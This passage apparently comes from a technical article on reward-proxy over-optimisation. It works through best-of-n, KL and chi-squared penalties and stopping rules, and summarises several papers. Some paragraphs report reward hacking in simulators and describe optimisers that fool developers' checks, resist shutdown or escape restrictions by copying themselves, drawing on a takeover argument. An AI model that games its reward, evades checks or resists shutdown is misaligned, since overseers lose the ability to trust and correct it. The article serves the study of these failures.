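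(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.8, so n ≈ 0.223 / q

| Probability of b | Crossover in samples | KL divergence of C at the crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 223 | 3.29 nats |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2,231 | 3.75 nats |
| 10⁻⁶ | 223,143 | 4.68 nats |

Making b rarer and moving the probability it loses to m doesn't change the last row of the previous table. Each proxy has the same true reward in the limit whether the crossover is at 223 samples or 223,143.

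The last column shows that a crossover can be far away measured in samples but close measured in KL divergence. When b becomes a thousand times rarer, the crossover takes a thousand times as many samples but only 1.4 more nats. Few developers would draw 223,143 samples for each prompt, but a training method that can raise the probability of b directly might easily cover the extra 1.4 nats. We also can't use KL divergence to compare C and D at the crossover, because best-of-n with D moves the model at most 1.90 nats, however many samples we draw.

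The formula works only if b is much rarer than g. If b has a probability of 0.01, with the extra probability taken from m, D is ahead at every n above 1, so there is no crossover. The formula still gives a crossover at about 22 samples.

The crossover also depends on how bad b is, so making b a thousand times rarer does little good if it also becomes a thousand times as harmful. If b has a true reward of −L, C becomes the worse proxy when the chance of picking b reaches 0.6 / (1 + L). For example, if b has a probability of one in a million and a true reward of −2,000, that threshold is 0.0003, which C reaches with only 300 samples.

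### Which policies a method can reach

Wahi repeats the five-answer calculation with a KL penalty and a weight λ on the proxy. As with best-of-n, optimising score A raises true reward from 0.3085 to about 0.67 and then lowers it, while optimising score B lowers it from the start.

Wahi stops at λ = 20, where score A still yields 0.398. If we continue with the same formula, A falls below 0.3085, the value with no optimisation, at about λ = 25. An experimenter who tried every λ up to 20 would see over-optimisation but would not see A do worse than no optimisation.

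Wahi also considers policies that can shift probability only in one fixed direction or its opposite, and only by a limited amount, as a simplified model of what someone can achieve by editing a prompt. At the maximum shift, score A yields 0.603 and score B yields 0.042. These policies cannot concentrate on the two rare answers that A overrates, but even a tightly bounded method can exploit B's error on the most common answer. Bounds protect much better against errors on rare outputs than on common ones.

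One of Wahi's results carries over from larger sets of policies to smaller ones. Define the gap of a policy as its expected proxy reward minus its expected true reward. If one set of policies contains another, the largest gap in the smaller set cannot exceed the largest gap in the larger set, because every policy in the smaller set is also in the larger one. Limiting what a system can do therefore never increases the proxy's largest possible overestimate of true reward.

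This result compares sets of policies for one proxy, so it doesn't rank proxies. Over all possible policies, the largest gap is 0.9 for both score A and score B, but within the limited family it is about 0.19 for A and 0.83 for B. The result also doesn't identify which policy an optimiser will find. A search through a large set may miss an exploit that a search through a smaller set finds quickly.

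Wahi's example with three equally likely outputs shows that we can't rank methods by how far they can move the model. If the proxy overrates one output by 1, the largest gap for a method limited to the large shift away from that output is 1/3, the same as for the unoptimised model, but the largest gap for a method limited to the shift of 0.013 nats towards it is 0.4.

If a proxy's errors all lie within an interval of width M, a shift of a given KL distance can change the gap by at most M × √(KL / 2). For the shift of 0.013 nats, this upper bound is about 0.08, and the actual change is 0.067. The bound is useful only if M is known, and heavy-tailed error without a maximum has no finite M.

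### Where the system starts

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth points out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about proxies that leave something out covers only the long run. Without further assumptions about the optimiser's path, the theorem gives no rate at which anything happens.

One of Neth's examples has two valuable features, happiness x and beauty y. Their sum is the true utility. Neither can be negative, and resources limit them to

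2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

If the proxy is happiness alone, optimisation ends with no beauty and happiness at about 4.25, so true utility is also about 4.25. That is worse than doing nothing if the world starts with 3 of each, a true utility of 6, but slightly better if it starts with 2 of each, a true utility of 4. Whether optimising the proxy beats doing nothing therefore depends on the starting point, even when the proxy and the limit are the same.

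The optimiser's path also matters. From the second starting point, an optimiser that uses up spare resources before sacrificing any beauty would raise true utility from 4 to 6, then lower it to 4.25. Stopping it at the peak would gain 2, eight times the 0.25 gained by letting it finish.

Neth proposes a condition, "Actual Balance", under which optimising the proxy must eventually turn out worse than doing nothing. It requires that some feature the proxy ignores is now above its minimum, and that every feasible state with this feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. The condition holds for the first starting point and fails for the second. Unlike the condition in the original theorem, it allows for a limit to how bad things can get. It still concerns only the end of the process. Neth acknowledges this, but adds that it would be foolish to hope that nobody lives to see the failure.

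### Rising strength

People who rank proxies by their limits can accept this arithmetic, since they expect optimisation strength to rise past any threshold eventually. A strong enough optimiser can defeat the common plan of building a system, checking whether it does what people want, and correcting it if not. The check is also a measurement, and the optimiser can satisfy it without doing what people want. The developers would then see good results until the failure, and possibly after it.

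A common reply is that optimisation strength will increase gradually, giving developers time to notice and correct problems. This can work without anyone knowing the crossover point in advance, but only if someone can recognise a bad output when they see it.

In the four-output example, raising n gradually gives warning of moderate harms but can easily miss a rare disaster. Suppose b has a true reward of −2 and a probability of one in a million. A developer raises n slowly and has people examine 100 of the selected outputs at each stage. By about n = 30,000, the chance of picking b is 3%, and 100 outputs will include it with a probability of about 95%. The crossover is still almost 200,000 samples away. If b instead has a true reward of −2,000, the crossover comes at 300 samples, when 100 outputs have only a 3% chance of including b.

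Neth discusses a similar strategy called "chill optimization". The developer optimises a proxy until true utility starts to fall, then stops, tries to build a better proxy and begins again. The developer needs to know only whether true utility is going up or down. Even that can be hard, because the effects of optimisation may be delayed, important features may be impossible to measure, and true utility may fall for unrelated reasons. An AI system might also resist being shut down.

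A more radical objection to relying on bounds is that restrictions fail by default against a sufficiently powerful agent. This claim is part of the argument for extinction that Kovarik and colleagues analyse but don't endorse. The agent might act through people or organisations, build tools or copies of itself that the restrictions don't cover, break the enforcement mechanism, or do something its designers never foresaw. Developers would then no longer set the optimisation strength.

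This objection applies only to agents that can affect their own restrictions. A program that draws 64 answers and returns the highest-scoring one cannot increase the number it draws. For an agent that runs code and deals with people, developers would need to know the strength at which the restrictions stop holding, as well as the crossover between the proxies. If the restrictions fail below the crossover, developers can no longer rely on them to keep the agent below it.

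### Fragile value

Another reason to care about the limit, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses, is that human value may be fragile. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that a future lacking just one part of it could be almost worthless. One of his examples is a future without boredom, in which people repeat a single perfect experience forever.

The closest thing to a formal argument for this that Carlsmith has seen is "extremal Goodhart". Two measures of value may agree well across the situations people normally meet, but extreme optimisation searches a far larger space, where the agreement breaks down. We then can't infer how good an outcome really is from the fact that it is best by the slightly wrong measure. We should expect it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter and energy, and most of those are worthless.

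Carlsmith says this is not a conclusive argument for needing a perfect goal, and its defenders need to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. The argument also gives a very coarse ranking of goals. If every imperfect goal leads to a random outcome, a nearly right goal is no safer than a badly wrong one.

The argument doesn't specify how different two sets of values must be before optimising for them leads to very different outcomes. Carlsmith illustrates this by applying the argument to people. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, agree with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, about most everyday cases. Under extreme optimisation, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it. By this standard, most people would be unsafe to one another, and a person whose values changed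 slightly after reading a book would be unsafe to their earlier self.

Carlsmith thinks people with different values can live together partly because of a balance of power, in which laws, incentives and other people's strength prevent anyone from optimising the whole world. On this view, much of what looks like a problem about values is a problem about how much power one agent has. Carlsmith doesn't find this very reassuring, since AI could upset the balance. A world shared by many AI systems also wouldn't be much better for people if none of the systems cared about them.

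The balance-of-power reply depends on a crossover. It works if the checks keep every agent below the strength at which pursuing its goals starts to conflict with other people's. History provides some evidence about where that point is for humans with ordinary powers, but very little about where it is for agents much more capable than those who check them.

### If nobody can locate the breaking point

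Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make the most direct case against relying on finite strength. They argue that nobody can write down what designers want as a mathematical function, so nobody can calculate the tail of the proxy's error, on which the tail theorems depend. They also think a favourable tail is unlikely for general-purpose systems, because the proxy leaves so many things unconstrained. They conclude that strong optimisation will plausibly do harm, and that nobody can tell in advance at what strength the harm begins.

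Their remedy is to limit optimisation, although their argument rests on theorems about unlimited optimisation. Developers could stop early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the model's capacity. But a developer cannot measure a safety margin from a point whose location is unknown.

Part of the paper supports the other side. Maier and colleagues argue that trained models never fully achieve their training objective because the model cannot represent the ideal solution, the training data are finite, and the training algorithm doesn't find the best available model. Finite data change what the model learns to pursue, which adds to the proxy's error. The other two keep the system below the proxy's maximum, so they act as bounds.

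Still, a developer can sometimes put a lower bound on the crossover without locating it. Suppose people examine 10,000 outputs of the reference policy in the four-output example and find no harmful ones. They can then be 95% confident that harmful outputs have a combined probability below about 3 in 10,000. If no output is worse than −2, C stays ahead of D until at least about 740 samples.

This result depends heavily on the assumption about the worst output. If a harmful output could have a true reward of −2,000, the same 10,000 checks would justify only one sample, which means no optimisation. The calculation also applies only to best-of-n, because training can make an output common that the reference policy almost never produces. Maier and colleagues' case is stronger where the possible damage has no known limit or the optimiser can change how likely each output is.

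A developer who knows neither the crossover nor the future strength must still choose a proxy. Suppose the system will normally use 64 samples, but someone might push it to the limit. Choosing C gains 0.391 in the normal case and loses 2.4 in the extreme case, so C has the higher expected true reward if the extreme case is less than 14% likely. The ordering in the limit gives the size of the loss in this calculation, but not its probability. If the harmful output has a true reward of −2,000 and a probability of one in a million, C is the better choice only if the probability of the extreme case is below about 1 in 4,500.

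## Theorems about optimisation under a penalty

How well a penalty on drift protects against a proxy's errors depends on how large the errors are, which outputs they affect, and how the penalty measures drift.

### Bounded errors

Optimisation can change the gap between proxy and true reward by at most M × √(KL / 2), where M is the width of the interval that contains all the errors. This is because optimisation moves some fraction of the probability from some outputs to others. At worst, that whole fraction moves from the output with the lowest error to the output with the highest, which changes the gap by at most M times the fraction. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the fraction to √(KL / 2).

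If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, M is at most 2. With M = 2, a shift of 0.02 nats can change the gap by at most 0.2. At 2 nats the bound is 2, which is uninformative because the gap always lies between −1 and 1 and so can never change by more than 2. Wahi points out that the bound applies equally to training, best-of-n and prompt editing, as long as the developer controls KL divergence itself. Limiting the number of edits to a prompt doesn't do this, since one short instruction can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

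The bound also guarantees that true reward changes by at least the gain in proxy reward minus M√(KL / 2). Tightening the penalty usually doesn't make this guarantee positive. For small shifts, the largest possible gain in proxy reward is about σ√(2 KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy, so the gain and the bound shrink at the same rate. The guarantee is therefore positive only if σ is more than half of M, which is not the case for Score A from the five-answer example (σ = 0.33, M = 1).

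The bound ranks proxies poorly. M is 1.00 for score A and 0.95 for score B, so the bound slightly favours B, even though B does harm at every strength.

### One model, two results

Marklund and colleagues study an agent that knows its environment and chooses whichever policy has the highest expected proxy reward. The true reward of an outcome lies between −1 and 1, and the designers fix the proxy before the agent learns about the environment. They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines:

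- The contemporary value is the best expected true reward of any policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- The primordial value is the best expected true reward when a capable agent maximises a reward function chosen with no such information. A superintelligent robot with a random reward function might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

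Choosing a policy at random can give a very different expected true reward from optimising a random reward function. Suppose there are 1,000 policies, of which 901 leave the world as it is, with a true reward of 1. The other 99 each lead to a different strange outcome with a true reward of 0. A policy chosen at random has an expected true reward of 0.901. An agent optimising a random reward function chooses among 100 outcomes, and the ordinary one has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking highest, so the agent's expected true reward is 0.01.

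Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold s, which lies between the two baselines. Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the information about the true reward that a proxy must carry to keep a capable agent above s:

information ≥ (1 / α) × KL( coin(s) ‖ coin(v) )

Here coin(s) is a coin that lands heads with probability s, and v is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that goes with it. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. The attainability α is the highest of these chances. A low α raises the bound because the proxy has to identify many safe outcomes in case most of them are impossible.

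If s = 0.5 and v = 0.01, the second factor is 2.3 bits. With an attainability of one in a billion, a safe proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A million preference labels, each a choice between two answers, carry at most a million bits, so a proxy built from them would lead to catastrophe. With an attainability of one in 100,000, the bound is only 233,000 bits. The same labels would meet that bound, but meeting it does not guarantee that a proxy is safe.

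The paper suggests much larger figures for a coding agent that runs an energy grid, perhaps terabytes to specify one safe outcome, multiplied by millions or billions of outcomes. But when s = 0.5, the second factor reaches a terabyte only if v is as small as about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. The argument that the amount of information needed is prohibitive therefore depends mainly on low attainability, unless optimising a random goal leaves almost exactly nothing of value.

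Theorem 1 also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, and that they carry no information about which outcomes are attainable. Independence is a strong assumption. If it holds, learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about a nearly identical one, but reward models are useful because they generalise between similar outputs.

Theorem 2 partly relaxes this assumption. It groups outcomes into known cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The bound keeps its form, but α becomes the attainability of a whole cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. If the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, the cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome. But if a cell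 contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with a one-in-a-million chance, the agent can reach the cell 63% of the time, and the bound is about 630,000 times smaller.

Neither theorem ranks the proxies that carry enough information. The true reward with its sign reversed carries exactly as much information as the true reward, but it is the worst possible proxy.

Theorem 3, "Goldilocks' law", concerns the same kind of agent under a KL penalty. For any positive limit on information, there is a proxy within that limit and a λ above zero for which expected true reward exceeds the contemporary value. The only substantive condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true reward. The proof uses a proxy made by multiplying the true reward by a small number η and adding normal noise to each outcome. At λ = 0, expected true reward then increases with λ at a rate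 of η times the average variance in true reward among those policies.

In the example with 1,000 policies, the variance is 0.089. With η = 0.1 and noise of standard deviation 1, true reward at first rises by 0.0089 per unit of λ, but the noise soon outweighs this gain. The proxy beats the contemporary value only for λ below about 0.11, and by at most about 0.00025. As λ grows without limit, true reward falls from about 0.9 to about 0.013. The same proxy can therefore succeed slightly at a finite λ and fail in the limit. Theorem 3 doesn't compare proxies, identify a λ at which a proxy succeeds, or guarantee a minimum gain.

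Letting λ grow also doesn't always turn the agent of Theorem 3 into the unrestricted agent of Theorem 1. In Theorem 3, the KL penalty applies to a probability distribution over policies, relative to a uniform distribution over the best uninformed ones. Any policy outside that group has an infinite penalty, so the agent never uses it, however large λ becomes. The agent does become unrestricted as λ grows if all policies look equally good in advance, as they do in the example.

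### Correlation under the reference policy

Developers usually have particular proxies to compare, and they can measure how well each one agrees with human judgement on ordinary outputs. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their theory in *Correlated Proxies* on this measurement. They require a proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy, and count the proxy as hacked if optimising it produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy.

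For weak optimisation of answers to a single prompt, correlation ranks proxies exactly. If a developer uses a KL penalty and keeps the divergence small, true reward changes by approximately

r × σ_R × √(2 KL)

where σ_R is the standard deviation of the true reward under the reference policy. Score A has r = 0.93 and score B has r = −0.43, so at 0.02 nats A gains about 0.063 and B loses about 0.029. By the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, B isn't a proxy at all.

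For stronger optimisation, they prove a lower bound that uses χ² divergence instead of KL divergence. The χ² divergence is the average ratio of an output's probability under the optimised policy to its probability under the reference policy, minus 1, where the average is taken over the optimised policy's outputs. (Adding 1 and taking the logarithm gives the Rényi divergence of order 2, which Zhang and colleagues used against heavy tails.) Raising an output's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 produces a KL divergence of 0.37 nats and a χ² divergence of 9.8. If the output's probability starts at one in a million instead, the KL divergence is only 1.06 nats, but the χ² divergence is about 10,000.

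For agents that take many actions, they measure the divergence between occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure gives the share of time that it spends in each situation taking each action, with less weight on later steps. For a language model that writes a single answer, this amounts to the probabilities of its answers. Theorem 5.1 of the paper then gives

(gain in true reward) / σ_R ≥ (1 / r) × ( (gain in proxy reward) / σ_P − √((1 − r²) χ²) )

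where σ_P is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. The theorem holds for every policy that does only things the reference policy sometimes does. It needs both standard deviations to be finite, which excludes error with the 1/t² tail used earlier. Its proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, which is a fraction 1 − r² of the proxy's variance.

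For best-of-n with score A, the two guarantees compare as follows.

| n | Actual change in true reward | Minimum change, from bounded error | Minimum change, from correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.168 | −0.092 | 0.122 |
| 8 | 0.371 | −0.269 | 0.298 |
| 16 | 0.317 | −0.363 | 0.277 |
| 64 | 0.046 | −0.581 | 0.015 |
| 100 | −0.018 | −0.644 | −0.128 |

The correlation bound guarantees an improvement up to about 67 samples, and A beats the unoptimised model up to 86. The bounded-error guarantee is negative throughout, and from n = 16 it adds no information, because true reward starts at 0.309 and cannot fall below zero. The correlation bound is also easier to use, because a developer can estimate r by having people judge a sample of ordinary outputs, whereas M depends on the worst errors on any output.

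### Where the ordering by correlation lapses

A higher correlation allows a stronger guarantee. Lemma A.2 in the paper shows that the guaranteed gain, in units of σ_R, can never exceed √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²)) / r. This factor is 0.05 for r = 0.1, 0.27 for r = 0.5 and 0.87 for r = 0.99. (A sentence in the main text has this backwards and describes the bound as decreasing in r.)

But a proxy with a higher guarantee doesn't necessarily lead to a higher true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation r between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which some policy improves both the proxy and true rewards, yet the guarantee is never positive. They also prove that for any r there is an environment in which maximising the guarantee gives the best possible true reward. There can therefore be no guarantee of improvement in one environment with a correlation of 0.99, while a correlation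 of 0.01 is enough to reach the best true reward in another.

The four-output example from the previous section shows how ordering proxies by correlation can fail within a single environment. That example gave only the proxies' rankings, so we now add scores. C scores m, k, g and b at 0, 0.4, 1 and 1.1, and D scores them at 0, 0.5, 0.45 and −2. The correlations are 0.93 for C and 0.87 for D. With a KL penalty and the same λ for both, C yields more true reward when λ is below about 24, and D yields more when λ is above it. Correlation orders the proxies correctly only below this crossover, because an output as rare as b hardly affects the correlation.

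If C's score for the harmful output b is raised from 1.1 to 10, C's correlation falls to 0.39, well below D's. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so C is still the better proxy from 2 to 223 samples. But the size of the scores matters under a KL penalty, and C's true reward is already −1.89 at λ = 1, compared with 0.16 for D. How well correlation ranks two proxies therefore depends on the optimisation method as well as its strength.

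### Penalties on actions and penalties on occupancy

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the policy controlled a few self-driving cars. The true reward was the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, the policy learned to block the slip roads onto a motorway so that traffic already on the motorway could move freely. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political downsides of lockdowns, and in a diabetes treatment simulator, it prioritised saving money on insulin. The other two environments were a small gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes and an RLHF task with a gold reward model.

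The table below gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the weight that worked best for each type of penalty. The figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
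| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all five environments, optimising the proxy without a penalty did worse than no optimisation, and optimising it with the χ² penalty did better. A flat score is therefore a better choice than the proxy unless the proxy is optimised with a well-chosen penalty. The experimenters picked the best penalty weight by looking at true reward, which a developer usually cannot observe, so choosing a good penalty is difficult in practice. But they found that true reward held up over a wider range of weights with χ² and occupancy penalties than with penalties on actions.

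The glucose result shows why a penalty on actions can fail. The optimised policy gave slightly less insulin at each step, so its actions stayed close to the reference policy's. Over time, though, the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Small changes can accumulate in the same way in any long task. Suppose an agent following the reference policy has a 0.1% chance per step of doing something irreversible, and optimisation raises this to 1%. The KL divergence is only 0.014 nats per step, but over 100 steps the chance of an irreversible mistake rises from 10% to 63%.

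Theorem A.5 in the paper generalises this result. For any penalty based on a broad family of divergences between action distributions, there is an environment and a correlated proxy for which some policy improves the penalised objective but lowers true reward. The developer fixes the penalty first, and the environment depends on that choice. The theorem shows that improving the penalised objective doesn't guarantee an improvement in true reward, but it doesn't show that the policy which maximises this objective is harmful.

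The advantage of occupancy penalties varied. When the researchers penalised only the situations that the traffic policy reached, and not its actions, the χ² penalty gave −2.18, worse than the KL penalty on actions. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on situations alone did best, at −10.24. For RLHF, penalties on actions and on occupancy are the same, so that experiment is only a comparison of χ² with KL. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. The experiments also used just one proxy per environment, so they provide evidence about which penalty to use, but not about whether correlation correctly ranks competing proxies.

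### Low average error and high regret

Developers often judge a reward model by its average error on outputs like those it was trained on. A policy optimised against a reward model with low average error can still have high regret, meaning that it earns much less true reward than the best available policy.

For example, suppose that one output has a reference probability of one in a million and a true reward of 0, while all other outputs have a true reward of 1. A reward model scores every other output correctly but gives the bad one 19.4. Its average error under the reference policy is only 0.00002. With a KL penalty and λ = 1, however, the optimal policy produces the bad output 99% of the time, and true reward falls from almost 1 to 0.01. The policy has moved 13.6 nats, because the proxy reward outweighs the penalty. (A cap of 1 nat would have kept the bad output below 10%.)

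The example works for any λ and any positive level of average error, if the bad output is rare enough. A bad output with reference probability q needs a score of roughly log(1/q) / λ to dominate the optimised distribution. This adds q × log(1/q) / λ to the average error, which goes to zero as q shrinks. But if q is fixed, a low enough average error rules out the failure.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves results with this structure for reinforcement learning more generally. A sufficiently low expected error in the reward model guarantees low regret, but how low the error must be depends on the data distribution. For any fixed level of error, there are distributions under which a reward model can have that error and still lead to high regret. Similar problems remain when the optimiser is regularised.

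In the same example, replacing the KL penalty with χ² and keeping λ = 1 lowers the bad output's probability from 0.99 to about 0.00001. The bad output would need a score of about two million to reach 0.99, and the reward model's average error would then be about 2, which is not low.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reach a similar conclusion about preference data collected in advance. They measure how well the data cover a policy π by

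coverage coefficient = E over y drawn from π of π(y) / π_ref(y)

which equals 1 plus the χ² divergence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a reward model's average error under π is at most the square root of this coefficient times its root-mean-square error under the reference policy. In the example, the root-mean-square error is 0.019 and the square root of the coefficient is 990, which gives a bound of 19.2. The actual average error is also 19.2, so accuracy on ordinary outputs can fail to carry over by as much as the bound allows.

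Huang and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a model from exploiting errors where the data are thin. They modify direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on preference data without a separate reward model, so that it also penalises χ² divergence. They prove that the amount of data needed to do nearly as well as any chosen policy then depends on how well the data cover that policy. Without such a penalty, the amount typically depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent. This result ranks training methods for a given set of data, not the reward functions that developers might have chosen as proxies.

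### Worst cases and typical proxies

The theorems about high regret are existence results. They show that low average error is not enough for safety, but they don't give the proportion of reward models that fail. The bad output in the example can take over only if the reward model overrates it enormously, its true reward is low, and training finds it.

Developers can limit the first of these. If all scores lie between 0 and 1 and λ = 1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply an output's probability by at most e, or about 2.7. An output with a probability of one in a million then stays below three in a million. With λ = 20 the limit is about 485 million, which is too high to constrain this output's probability. Bounding the scores therefore helps only if λ is also bounded.

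The second condition gives only limited reassurance, because even if most overrated outputs are good, a single bad one that scores far above the rest is enough to make optimisation go wrong.

Kwa and colleagues searched for inputs that the Starling reward model overrates. The highest-scoring input they found was so improbable under the reference policy that, with a KL penalty, λ would have to exceed about 520 for the optimal policy to give it even a 1% chance. A developer using a smaller λ need not worry about that input. But a more probable input with the same score would have a lower threshold, since the threshold is proportional to the logarithm of the input's improbability.

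## Theorems about stopping early and about choosing among good-enough options

Instead of penalising drift, a developer can stop optimising before the proxy reaches its maximum, or have the system pick at random among outputs that score well enough. The developer then has to set the stopping point or the cut-off score, and the known methods for setting these differ in what the developer must know.

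### Policies as points in a polytope

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies agents in environments with finitely many situations and actions. A policy's occupancy measure is a list with one number for each action in each situation, which the paper treats as a point in a space with many dimensions. The points for all policies fill a polytope, a flat-sided solid like a pyramid, and the policies at its corners never choose at random.

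A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in its list. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space along which expected reward rises at a constant rate. Maximising a proxy means going as far as possible in the proxy's direction, which leads to a corner unless several policies tie.

Karwowski and colleagues measure how far a proxy is from the true reward by the angle between them, after removing any part of either reward that is the same for every policy. At 0° the two rewards rank all policies identically, and at 180° they rank them in opposite orders.

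For a single choice among three options, the polytope is a triangle. Suppose that options u, v and w have true rewards of 4, 5 and 0, and that proxy E scores them 5, 4 and 0. Both lists average 3, and subtracting the average leaves (1, 2, −3) and (2, 1, −3). The cosine of the angle is

(1 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 3) / 14 = 13/14

so the angle is about 22°. For a single choice, this cosine is the correlation between proxy and true reward when all options are equally likely. Laidlaw and colleagues instead weight options by how often the reference policy picks them.

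### Turning a corner

Suppose the optimiser starts by choosing each option a third of the time, which gives a true reward of 3. It then follows steepest ascent, always moving in the available direction that raises proxy reward fastest. With proxy E, it moves probability from w to u and v, and true reward rises too because the angle is below 90°. When w's probability reaches zero, u has probability 5/9, v has 4/9, and true reward is 4.44.

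The optimiser has now reached an edge of the triangle. It can gain more proxy reward only by moving along the edge, which shifts probability from v to u. True reward falls to 4 by the time the optimiser reaches the corner where it always picks u.

In Karwowski and colleagues' general explanation of over-optimisation, the optimiser has to turn each time it reaches a boundary, and the new direction may lower true reward. In the triangle, this can happen only if the angle between proxy and true reward exceeds 11°, the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the edge. They also prove that the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance never increases along the path. Later stretches therefore point less directly along the proxy, and the risk of losing true reward grows.

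### A stopping rule

Now suppose the developer doesn't know the true reward, but knows that its angle to the proxy is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that some true reward within that angle would fall during a move exactly when

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (size of the proxy)

where the size of the proxy is the fastest rate at which it can rise in any direction. Their rule is to stop before the first such move. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round.)

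Proxy E has a size of √14, or 3.74, and the sine of 22° is 0.37, so the threshold is 1.39. Proxy reward rises by 3.74 per unit of distance towards the edge but by only 0.71 along it, so the rule stops the optimiser at the edge, where true reward is 4.44.

The true rewards could instead be 5.71, 2.86 and 0.43, which are also 22° from E. The rule would stop at the same point, again with a true reward of 4.44, although continuing to the corner would have raised it to 5.71. Stopping therefore loses 1.27 here, whereas it gained 0.44 in the original case. Such losses can occur because the rule picks the point on the path with the highest worst-case true reward over all reward functions of a given size within the angle.

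To use the rule, a developer needs an upper bound on the angle. If the bound is too high, optimisation stops too soon, and if the bound is below the actual angle, true reward can fall as far as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data behind the proxy, or from expert judgements of the true reward. In a large environment, the developer also has to estimate occupancy measures by running the policy many times, which can take a lot of computation and give noisy estimates.

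They also describe a version in which the developer reaches the stopping point, learns more about the true reward, improves the proxy and continues optimising. This resembles the "chill optimization" that Neth discusses, except that the developer doesn't wait for true reward to fall. The process ends at the best policy if the angle bound shrinks to zero as the developer collects more information.

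### 30,400 small experiments

Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff to avoid, branching trees, and random environments with up to 512 situations. In each run they drew two random reward functions, took one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by averaging the two with different weights. They then optimised each proxy at different strengths. One of their two methods rewarded the agent for choosing at random, which for a single choice is the same as a KL penalty with a uniformly random reference policy.

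True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases. Many falls were small. In a follow-up set of random environments, the average fall was just under 0.03, including runs with no fall, on a scale from 0 (the worst policy) to 1 (the best). The number of situations made no significant difference.

With the stopping rule, true reward never fell, but stopping early lost an average of 10% of the true reward in the random environments and 44% in the cliff environments. The median loss in the random environments was only about 0.1%, so a minority of runs accounts for most of that average. Some runs gained from stopping, but in every type of environment an agent that maximised the proxy did better on average than one that followed the rule. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall in true reward is essential. They could calculate the angle because they knew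 the true reward. A developer who doesn't know it would have to allow for error and stop even sooner.

### Whether a smaller angle means more true reward

Another proxy for the three options, F, scores u, v and w at 1, 6 and 2. It has the same size as E but lies 60° from the true reward.

| Proxy | Angle | True reward at the start | True reward under the stopping rule | True reward in the limit |
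|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 22° | 3.00 | 4.44 | 4.00 |
| F | 60° | 3.00 | 4.17 | 5.00 |

E is ahead at first because it has the smaller angle, and true reward initially rises at a rate proportional to the cosine of the angle. F overtakes E once each policy has moved about 0.65 units from the start, and it stays ahead in the limit because it gives the best option the highest score. A smaller angle therefore doesn't mean more true reward at every optimisation strength, and a developer who uses the stopping rule should prefer E even though it loses in the limit.

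The proxies in the experiments could not show this kind of reversal because each is a weighted average of the true reward and something else. With more weight on the true reward, the angle between the proxy and the true reward is smaller, and the policy that maximises the proxy earns at least as much true reward.

At finite optimisation strength, even these averaged proxies can come out in the wrong order. Suppose three options have true rewards of 1, 0.9 and −1.9, and another function of about the same size scores them 2, −1 and −1. With a KL penalty, a uniform reference policy and λ = 3, optimising the true reward gives an expected true reward of 0.957, because the policy still often picks the second-best option. Optimising the other function, which is 58° away, gives 0.9996. That function exaggerates the small difference between the top two options, so the policy moves 1.10 nats from the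 reference instead of 0.42. The order is wrong only because the same λ allowed different amounts of KL divergence. At equal KL divergence, optimising another function could not do better than optimising the true reward.

In the experiments, proxies at a smaller angle tended to peak later and fall less, but the angle explained only about 8% of the variation in the size of the fall and 12% in the position of the peak. The angle also doesn't account for how common each output is. In the four-output example, it is 13° for proxy D and 109° for proxy C, although C is better from 2 to 223 samples.

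### Limits within reach

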